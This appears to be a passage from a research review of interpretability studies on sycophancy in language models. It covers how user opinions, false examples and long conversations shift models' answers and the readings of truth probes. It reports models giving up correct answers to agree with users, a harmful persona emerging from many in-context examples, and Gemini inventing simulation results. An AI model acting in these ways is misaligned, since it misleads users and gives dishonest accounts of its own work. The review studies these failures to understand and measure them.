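Here b is the model's starting inclination, m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Steering therefore acts like a change of prior, while examples add evidence. If α is 0, this is the linear version used earlier to explain why the Hitler persona appears suddenly. If α is positive, each further example counts for less. With b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the persona becomes more likely than not at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers that number to 16.

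Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on combinations they had left out when fitting it, and found a correlation of 0.98 between its predictions and the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five personas. The predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. The formula also fitted a task in which the examples gave new meanings to sentiment labels. The formula is useful for forecasting when a long context will suddenly change a model's behaviour.

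The formula's fit is weaker evidence that the model performs Bayesian inference. Many processes that gradually accumulate a signal would produce the same S-shaped curve, and the formula describes average behaviour better than individual answers. Independent examples would also add equal amounts of evidence, but earlier work had found that later examples count for less, which is why Bigelow and colleagues introduced α. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that mathematical results linking in-context learning to Bayesian inference hold under specific assumptions and don't cover arbitrary prompts.

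The formula also applies to inferences about which persona should answer. A model that infers from 100 examples that the user wants a narcissist's answers may have reasonably updated its interpretation of the task, and its beliefs about the world may be the same as before.

### Comparing models with an ideal observer

It is easier for a model to shift its confidence in the right direction than by the right amount. To measure the amount, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, 2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. They rescaled the first model's probabilities to match how often it was right and used Bayes' rule to calculate how far its confidence should move.

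When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have on average, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far as it should have. With two options, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched more than half the time even when its confidence was much higher than the adviser's accuracy.

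| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma's response to the 50% adviser is the clearest failure, because that advice was equivalent to a coin toss. Gemma erred in the opposite direction when it could see its own first answer. Its confidence in that answer rose by about 0.21 without any new information, and opposing advice changed the answer 39% of the time instead of 85%. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in other models too.

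In other tests, models update too little. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models with up to 14 billion parameters on less direct evidence, such as a taste for "social observers" as a clue that someone's favourite author is Jane Austen. They compared the change in a model's odds between two authors with the change implied by the likelihood it gave the evidence under each author. In the largest model of each family, the correlation between the observed and implied changes was between 0.60 and 0.74, and larger models generally did better. But the observed changes were less than half the implied size. Perhaps models overreact when the context names an answer and underreact when they have to infer what a clue implies, but these experiments differ in too many ways to establish that. Imran and colleagues also suspect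 that their measure is affected by how improbable the wording of the evidence was.

A Bayesian's forecasts should also not drift on average when it conditions on data it generated from those forecasts, because such data contain no new information. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments by Falck and colleagues in which language models violated this requirement.

Models update much more accurately when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify a protein in an invented science, and gave them the prior probabilities and the probability of every experimental result. Even recent open models were soon far from the correct probabilities when they answered without reasoning, but their answers were almost exact in the simpler version of the task when they reasoned first. In a version with no exact solution, Gemini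 2.5 Pro made up the output of simulations it could not run, but it was as successful as the ideal observer once it had a programming tool.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities for related events were consistent. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, most sets of answers broke a basic rule of probability. For example, a model could give a higher probability to a narrow event than to a broader one that included it. When they asked for all the probabilities in one conversation, Gemini's failures fell to 10% of the sets, and Gemma 4 31B failed on one set in 30. Earlier answers in the context can therefore make a model's stated beliefs more coherent, even though Gemma 3's own earlier answer made it too confident.

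The protein task shows that a model can calculate a proper update when it has all the numbers. A user who says "I believe the answer is B" gives none of those numbers, so the model has to estimate how often such a user is right.

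## Do models override a correct answer they have already computed?

When a model that would otherwise answer correctly agrees with a user's wrong answer, it may have computed the correct answer and then overridden it, or it may never have computed it. Overriding would change what the model reports without changing the answer it had already computed. A model processes its input through dozens of layers before it produces an answer, so researchers can look for the correct answer in the activations of intermediate layers.

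### False examples

The idea of a late override comes from an experiment in *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) in which no user stated an opinion. Models saw up to 40 in-context examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, and then classified a new item. The example labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, with every item of one class given the name of another. The researchers tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 datasets. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 wrong examples than after 40 correct ones.

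Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read an answer at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the model had seen correct or wrong examples. In later layers, it kept rising after correct examples and fell after wrong ones. They call the point where the two accuracies diverge the critical layer, and place it where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

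If later layers override a correct answer, removing them should improve accuracy. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy when the researchers set parts of the model after layer 16 to zero.

| Removed after layer 16 | After wrong examples | After correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| The small neural networks | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

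Late attention accounts for nearly all of the recoverable loss. But even with both parts removed, wrong examples lower GPT-J's score by about 16 points, more than half of the original gap, so the false labels had already affected the answer by layer 16. Removing late layers helped other models much less. GPT2-XL gained under three points, and GPT-NeoX gained less than one, which is within the margin of error.

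Each layer has attention heads that select earlier tokens and copy information from them. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new one and make those labels more likely. In a toy task where the examples labelled vegetables "sport", such a head would attend to "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic" when the new item was "beet". The researchers used this task to pick the five GPT-J heads that did this most, and set their output to zero. On the 14 real datasets, this shrank the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy after correct examples. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap.

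These heads clearly contribute to the false answers, but a model that copies a label isn't necessarily suppressing a belief. Someone who labels every vegetable "sport" probably wants the next vegetable labelled "sport" too, so the model may have changed its interpretation of the task. Halawi and colleagues tested whether the models were just learning a new code by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset of film reviews. The middle layers then did no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that the real meaning of the labels matters. Another explanation is that the middle layers associate a favourable review with the word "positive" before the model has worked out any answer to the task.

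### Pressure from a user

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern in sycophancy. They gave seven models, each with about seven billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average.

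The logit lens readings for Llama-3.1-8B were similar with and without the user's opinion for the first ten layers. They separated around layers 16 to 19, moving towards the correct answer without the opinion and towards the user's answer with it. Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge. But they also observe that, with an opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", so the lens did not detect a correct answer that the opinion could have overridden.

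They then used activation patching in both directions. Inserting an activation from a run without the opinion into a run with it cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised the rate at which Llama chose the wrong option to 47%, although the prompt contained no opinion. These results can't show where the opinion took effect, because the researchers patched layer 32, Llama's last. After that layer the model only converts the activation into token probabilities, so the patch carries over a finished answer. The patch in Qwen2.5-7B has much the same problem, because it was at layer 27 of 28.

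### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register the user's error. The study covers twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one task, the user proposed an answer to a trivia question and asked "Am I correct?" In another, the model judged whether a statement was true or false. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between right and wrong answers, and listed the top heads for each task. The two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, whereas chance would produce about one shared head.

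Gemma-2-2B had 13 such shared heads among its top 15. Silencing them raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy on true/false judgments (69% to 70%). The model therefore needs these heads to avoid agreeing with a user's false claims, but not to judge a statement presented by itself.

This is weaker evidence that the model detects an error and agrees anyway, because if the heads carry an error signal, silencing them removes that signal from the model that then agrees more. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it agreed with the user's false claims every time. A probe trained on its activations to tell wrong opinions from right ones could also tell false statements from true ones, ranking a random pair of one true and one false statement correctly 85% of the time. So its activations contained information about the error while it was agreeing, though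 it may not have used that information.

Qwen3-8B also complicates the account of what the heads do, because silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points instead of raising it. Its true/false accuracy stayed at 50%, but that is chance level, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on agreement, but removing the sycophancy direction from the model's activations raised it by 10.5 points. Pandey suggests that large models have enough redundancy to compensate for a few missing heads.

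The evidence for a late override is also weaker in larger models. Pandey applied the logit lens to three models and compared trials in which the model agreed with a false claim with those in which it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the two kinds of trial peaked at layer 19 of 26, at 127% above its final value. In Mistral-7B, it peaked at layer 30 of 32, at 89% above its final value. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the last layer. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

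Even the peak in Gemma is doubtful evidence for an override. If a model computed the correct answer in every trial and abandoned it late in some of them, those trials would look like the others in the middle layers and diverge near the end. A large difference in the middle layers suggests that the model was already processing the trials that ended in agreement differently.

The findings also don't extend to matters of opinion. When Pandey used claims with no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", many of the same heads ranked highly, but their output pointed in an unrelated direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was below 0.14 in absolute value between the opinion and factual directions, compared with averages of 0.43 to 0.81 between the sycophancy and factual directions. Silencing the heads had small effects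 on agreement with opinions, and whether agreement rose or fell depended on the model. Most of the questions in Geng and colleagues' experiments on debates and books were moral or political, so we can learn little from Pandey's error signal about what happened inside the models there.

Training against sycophancy may leave the signal in place. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with false claims 39% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta made by changing the later stages of that model's training, agreed only 3.5% of the time, yet the share of top attention heads common to both tasks fell only from 79% to 71%.

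### The opinion arrives before the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (September 2026) distinguished the point at which the user's opinion appears from the point at which the model selects an answer. Earlier studies had not separated the two. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU questions about science, medicine and engineering, keeping only those that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user named a wrong option. For Llama, these were about a third of the questions it reliably answered correctly on its own.

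Each question had a plain version, a version with an added opinion, and a version with no opinion in which the correct option and a wrong one swapped letters. The swap gave a model that had answered D a legitimate reason to answer B. The researchers patched the last token's activation from the plain version into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back towards the original letter.

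If Δ is the model's score for the original letter minus its score for the new one, the share of the change that the patch reverses is

share reversed = (Δ patched − Δ changed) / (Δ plain − Δ changed)

where "changed" means the version with the opinion or the exchanged letters, before patching. Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain version and −4 with the opinion. A patch that brings it to 0 has reversed half of the change.

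When only the letters had changed, patching Llama had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, where Llama settles on an answer. With the opinion, patching began to have an effect at about layer 12, so some information about the opinion reached the last token several layers before an answer did. The logit lens did not show this. Its readings for all four options stayed near 25% until layer 16, with or without the opinion. The reading for the user's answer then rose where the correct answer's would have risen without the opinion.

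A few early attention heads transmit the user's opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of them with their outputs from the plain run reduced Llama's sycophancy on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. Doing the same with ten heads reduced it to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. In Llama, eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of giving its name or letter, so the heads do more than copy a word.

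Chen and colleagues also transplanted the outputs of these heads into unrelated questions. This raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as doing the same with the later heads, which retrieve answers. The early heads apparently carry a pointer to the user's preferred option, which makes sense only within the original prompt. Most of the early heads were already active in Llama before it was tuned as an assistant, but tuning more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest and left the later heads almost unchanged.

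The mechanism differed when the user only said "Are you sure?" without naming an alternative. Only four of the ten most influential heads were the same. Several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This result is the closest in the study to an override, but the model had already written its first answer in the conversation, so the heads may have read it from the text. The analysis excludes Gemma because it gave in too rarely.

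### Do the accounts conflict?

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested persuasive passages instead of a bare opinion. They found that a few heads in the middle layers copy whichever answer option they attend to. Earlier heads read keywords in the passage and alter one feature of the activations at the option tokens, which redirects the copying heads to the wrong option. In Llama-3, the most important copying head is in layer 17, the same layer where Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B begins to retrieve an answer.

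| Study | Models | Task | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 11 models, up to 20B parameters | Classifying text after wrong examples | Late heads copy false labels |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven models of about 7B | MMLU after a user's wrong opinion | Readings separate around layers 16–19 in Llama |
| Pandey | Twelve models, 1.5B–72B | Trivia, with the user asking "Am I correct?" | The same heads respond to errors in both tasks |
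| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2, Gemma-3 | Factual questions after a persuasive passage | The passage redirects heads that copy an option |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | MMLU after a user's wrong opinion | The opinion arrives before any answer |

Wang's and Chen's teams both studied Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and got broadly similar lens readings. They interpret the readings differently, and Chen's team has better evidence for its interpretation. The opinion influences which answer the model retrieves. Neither study found an earlier correct answer that the opinion displaced, so "override" is a misleading word for this case.

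Pandey's results are compatible with this because they come from a different task. A user who asks "Am I correct?" asks the model to assess a claim, so its activations should carry information about whether the claim is false. A model could have that information about option B without having selected option D. Chen and colleagues also point out that Pandey found the heads by contrasting right opinions with wrong ones, which would pick out heads that respond to truth rather than heads that carry the user's opinion. The accounts conflict only if "registering the error" means that the model has already selected the correct answer.

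If frontier models work like Llama, this would help explain why Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy hardly depended on who would read the answer. A model that never retrieves the correct answer would give the same answer even to a private grader. But nobody has traced these mechanisms in a frontier model.

### What the logit lens can miss

The logit lens detects an answer only if it is already in the form that the last layer uses. In Llama, the lens did not detect the opinion between layers 12 and 16, although patching showed that the opinion was affecting the result. The researchers also applied the lens at the last token, so it would miss information still at the answer options, where Sun and colleagues found the feature that persuasion changes.

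Halawi and colleagues note that a probe can often extract an answer from activations even if the model doesn't use it, whereas the lens reads along directions that the model later uses to produce words. Finding a correct answer in the middle layers with the lens would therefore be good evidence of a later override, but not finding one is poor evidence that the model never represented the answer.

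The way researchers summarise the readings matters too. Wang and colleagues rescaled the four options' scores at each layer so that the highest became 1 and the lowest became 0, which can make four nearly equal scores in an early layer look like a definite preference.

One improvement is the tuned lens, which trains a small translation step for each layer so that the layer's activations better predict the model's final output. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* because earlier layers may encode information differently from the last layer.

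### Models that reason before answering

A model can reach or abandon the correct answer in its written reasoning. Feng and colleagues asked six models to answer either immediately or after step-by-step reasoning. The prompt suggested a wrong option and attributed it to either the user or a Stanford professor. The table shows how often each model adopted that option on factual and mathematical questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion.

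| Model | User: at once → after reasoning | Professor: at once → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became more sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that the length of the reasoning was only weakly related to sycophancy. Longer reasoning went with more sycophancy in some models and less in others.

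When reasoning did end in the suggested answer to a factual question, the most common pattern was inconsistency, in which the text supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one. In some of these cases, the override is visible in the text. Successful resistance was less visible, because the reasoning usually reached the original answer without mentioning the suggestion.

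Feng and colleagues also applied the tuned lens at ten points in the reasoning of the three smallest open models. The internal preference shifted steadily, and they conclude that the prompt does not settle the outcome in advance. Part of this shift follows from how they sorted the cases. One group, for example, consisted of questions on which the model was sycophantic when it answered at once but not after reasoning, so some movement away from the suggestion was inevitable. The lean towards the suggestion also grew in cases where the model was sycophantic both times, which is more informative.

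In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions to find which sentences in their reasoning changed the final answer. A user talked about the topic for several turns, often with some personal stake in it, and then suggested a wrong answer. For each sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko generated 20 continuations starting just before the sentence and 20 starting just after. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points.

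In one conversation, a user whose grandmother had lived in a village destroyed by a tsunami suggested that plate boundaries cause tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and shifted towards the user's answer, and the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer fell from 5.4 to −2.4. This is much clearer evidence of a model abandoning a correct answer than any of the layer-by-layer readings.

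It is unclear how typical this case is. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 conversations, an average of nearly three each. Accuracy can fall by at most 100 points without recovering, so a conversation can contain more than two anchors only if accuracy recovers in between. Either the models changed course repeatedly or the estimates from 20 continuations were noisy.

Probe results somewhat support the idea that agreement develops during reasoning. At the end of the prompt, probes detected sycophancy with 55% to 68% accuracy, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. At the end of an anchor sentence, accuracy was 73% to 78%. Some increase would be expected because Duszenko selected the anchors for their effect on the outcome. The probes may also partly reflect what the model has just written. In a related test, a classifier that saw only the words of the reasoning matched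 the probe for Qwen-7B and beat it by nearly nine points for Falcon-H1R-7B. The probe was about 15 points better for the Llama model, so at least for that model, the activations contained information about the coming agreement that the wording did not.

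## Does a conversation change what a model represents as true?

Most sycophancy experiments involve one question and one wrong suggestion. A long conversation can contain dozens of false claims, some of them in the model's own replies, so it might change which statements the model's activations represent as true, as well as the model's answers. Researchers look for such changes with truth probes, but what a probe measures depends on its training examples.

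### Training and reading a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a standard procedure:

1. Collect equal numbers of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run the model on each statement and save the activation h from one layer at the last token, which can contain information from the whole sentence.
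3. Subtract the average activation μ.
4. Use logistic regression to find a vector of weights w that best separates the true statements from the false ones.
5. Test the result on statements that were not used in training.

The probability that the probe gives to "true" is

p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w is the truth direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 weights, one for each number in the activation. To score a new statement, a researcher multiplies each number in its activation by the matching weight and adds up the results. The score is in log-odds, so a score of 0 means the probe gives the statement a 0.5 probability of being true, 2 means 0.88, and −2 means 0.12.

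Researchers usually report a probe's success as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false statement higher gets 0.

### What a probe can pick up besides truth

Logistic regression uses any feature that separates the true training statements from the false ones, and truth may be only one such feature. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like the one about Paris was almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would produce this pattern. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

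The prompt also affects a probe's readings. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to the old ones. The old probes also became much less accurate at some layers. The added question contains no information about the facts being tested, so a change in a probe's reading doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed its view of a fact.

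A probe's truth score can also reflect whether an answer follows instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes tested usually scored the wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception gave reversed readings on some other tests. The researchers then trained a probe on ordinary facts plus questions where the system prompt demanded a false answer, and it ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. This probe was designed to pass such a test, but the result shows that the choice of training examples can fix the problem.

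There is also reason to expect context to affect even a good truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn to separate true from false because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next.

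They tested the idea by training very small models on pairs of facts. Both facts in a pair were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise the model saw two random answers. When there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is saves the model

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second answer. The saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Even at 0.99, the setting for most of their results, the models learned to separate true from false along a line. If large models acquire truth directions in a similar way, those directions partly describe how reliable the surrounding text is, and a conversation full of false claims should affect them.

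### Adding a premise

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a premise before a statement and measured how the premise changed truth probes' readings of the statement. In one set of prompts, the premise described a picture the model could not see. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" came before the statement "The children are wet." Another set used school science questions, which the model might be able to answer without the premise.

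Each premise was followed by a verdict that it was correct or incorrect. The table shows the average probability of truth for Llama2-7B, as estimated by logistic regression probes trained without premises.

| Before the statement | School science | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting premise, described as correct | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Supporting premise, described as incorrect | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
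| Contradicting premise, described as incorrect | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Contradicting premise, described as correct | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The readings moved in the right direction after a premise described as correct, although the probes' training data contained no premises. Some of the gap on the science questions may reflect information the model already had, because the row without a premise seems to combine right and wrong answers. The picture results are stranger, because a description of children playing in water raised the probability that the children were wet, and raised it slightly more when the prompt called the description incorrect than when it called it correct. The probe seems to have responded to the topic of the premise and mostly not to whether the prompt called it correct.

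Irrelevant premises also had large effects. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, then divided the resulting change in the probe's reading by the change the relevant premise caused. For the probes in the table, the ratios were between 0.90 and 1.11, so on average irrelevant text moved the reading about as far as the relevant premise did. Training the probes on prompts that contained premises lowered the ratios to between 0.52 and 0.72. Probe experiments therefore need neutral filler as a comparison, just as experiments on answers do.

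The researchers found no layer that represents the model's view of a statement before context has affected it. Such a layer would let a probe judge statements better than chance while being insensitive to premises. They also found that in the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version depended more than the untuned version on whether the prompt called the premise correct. This suggests that tuning makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true.

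To test whether the truth direction has a causal role, the researchers ran Llama2-13B on premises described as correct and shifted the activations at the end of each premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The probability of statements that followed from the premise fell by about ten percentage points at most, and the probability of statements that contradicted it rose. So whether the model represents the premise as true affects how it represents the next statement. The researchers measured this effect along the same direction they had shifted, so the result does not show how much the model's written answers would change.

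### Which true statements are least stable?

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for statements that models stop accepting after reading claims that are neither true nor false. They placed 100 such claims before a true statement and asked 21 open models whether the statement was true, false or neither. Some claims came from fiction, for example that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented words, for example that the city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. Their measure is

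retraction rate = true statements the model no longer accepts / true statements it accepted before

In the median model, the invented claims led to retraction rates of 51% to 53% for true statements about cities, compared with 17% to 27% for the fictional claims. For word definitions, the rates were 49% to 67% and 29% to 34%, respectively. An answer of "neither" counted as a retraction, so some retractions may reflect a change in interpretation, with the model treating the questions as being about an imaginary world.

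The retracted statements often contained rare words such as "ptomaine", technical terms, or ambiguous place names, such as Lima in Ohio. Others were borderline, such as "A violin is a string", or lacked a needed qualification, such as a statement about whether morphine treats colic. Another language model proposed these themes and the researchers reviewed them, so they are only a rough guide to which beliefs are fragile.

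The study also reports retraction rates below 8% for truth probes. In these experiments, the researchers put nothing in the context. They kept the activations the same, labelled the fictional or invented statements as true, and retrained the probe. The low rates show that the boundary between true and untrue statements is not very sensitive to those labels. The experiments didn't test how a conversation would affect the activations, so the rates are not evidence that the models' internal states were much more stable than their answers.

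### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues tracked the outputs of truth probes through whole conversations, mostly with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They used generic questions, whose answers should not depend on the conversation, and questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). They had a language model rewrite each question so that the opposite answer was true, which prevented a probe from succeeding just by favouring "Yes" or "No".

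They summarised the readings for a set of questions as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score in log-odds, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other one. A question whose factual answer scores 3 and whose other answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers generally look more factual to the probe.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The prompt then included two example answers from the model: all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica, and the Earth is larger than the sun. After the announcement, the probe separated factual from non-factual answers much less clearly. After the examples, it reversed, scoring non-factual answers as more factual than factual ones. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers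 also reversed.

The model had presumably not come to believe that head offices were in Antarctica. The probe might have detected the appropriate answer, which in an ordinary conversation is usually the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on a mixture of questions asked in a fresh context and questions asked on opposite day, with labels that still followed the facts. The retrained probe had to use a direction that matched the facts whether or not the model was supposed to answer truthfully. Von Klinski and colleagues later used similar training to separate truth from obedience.

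### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. As each conversation progressed, the retrained probe still separated factual from non-factual answers to generic questions, but its margin on questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

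Gemma's own answers changed too. The table gives the percentage that were factual.

| Questions | Fresh context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

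A score of 0% means that the model consistently took the other side, since a model that was only confused about chakras would still get about half of the yes/no questions right. The result for consciousness is less extreme, and the correct answers are more debatable because the researchers counted a denial of conscious experience as factual. The model called itself a god in the chakras conversation, so it is less surprising that the conversation also lowered accuracy on questions such as "Are you a large language model?"

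The stability of the general facts comes partly from the method. The researchers chose which layer to read by testing the probe on generic questions in several contexts, including the conversations themselves, which favours a layer where the probe stays accurate on those questions. However, the order of the results was the same at every layer they could compare. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe could reliably detect factuality, and continued in the later layers.

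A model might react differently to a conversation it had produced itself than to a replay of someone else's words, so the researchers also held the consciousness conversation live with Gemma, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could. The margin reversed in much the same way.

### Arguments, stories and corrections

Lampinen and colleagues next used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings reversed with every message, depending on which side the model was playing, which suggests that the conversation had not caused a lasting change in what the model represents as true.

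The readings changed much less when the model had written a story at the user's request. They hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model, also named Gemma, that gains consciousness, but still less than in the conversations. Both stories contain many false claims, so the content alone can't explain the difference. It may matter whether the model has made the claims in its own voice, but the text also differs in each of these comparisons.

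At the end of the chakras conversation, the user said that the model was being evaluated and asked it to identify anything problematic in its replies, and a scripted reply criticised them. After this correction, the margin on chakra questions moved back towards the factual answers but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. The probe reading could therefore change without a matching change in the answers.

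### Model size and steering

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, while the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smaller model may be worse at following a long conversation, so the difference is not necessarily due to size itself. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it was unsuitable for the longer conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in a fresh context, which is close to guessing.

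They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a direction without labels by requiring the probabilities of opposite answers to add up to 1. It was less robust, and after a conversation it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

The steering experiment used a separate probe, trained on the token just before the answer, where the activation can still affect what the model says. In a fresh context, pushing activations along this probe's direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely. On consciousness questions, the push had similar effects in both contexts. A developer who tested this intervention only in short conversations, or only on questions about consciousness, would have missed that it can have the opposite effect.

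### Did the model's beliefs change?

In the replayed conversations, the answers and the probe readings changed together. We would expect this if the model's beliefs had changed, whereas a change only in what it reports should leave the readings unchanged. But the readings would also change if the probe measured which answer fits the conversation. Training the probe on opposite day makes this less likely, but opposite day is only one way the expected answer can differ from the true one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* includes a similar warning that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

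The most important limitation, which Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, is that they took the readings at the answer token, after supplying the answer themselves, so the activation they read can't have caused the model to choose that answer. The steering experiment doesn't resolve this because it used different activations. They also note that asking the question might itself change the role the model is playing, that they tested few conversations, and that they did not find the mechanism behind the changes.

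When the margin reverses, the model still separates factual from non-factual answers, but the two have switched sides relative to the truth direction from other contexts. If the model had lost the distinction, the margin would be near zero. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting answers that the model had changed to please a user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of statement together, including the sycophantic ones, worked well on each. So when an old probe fails in a new context, the model may still represent the information along another direction.

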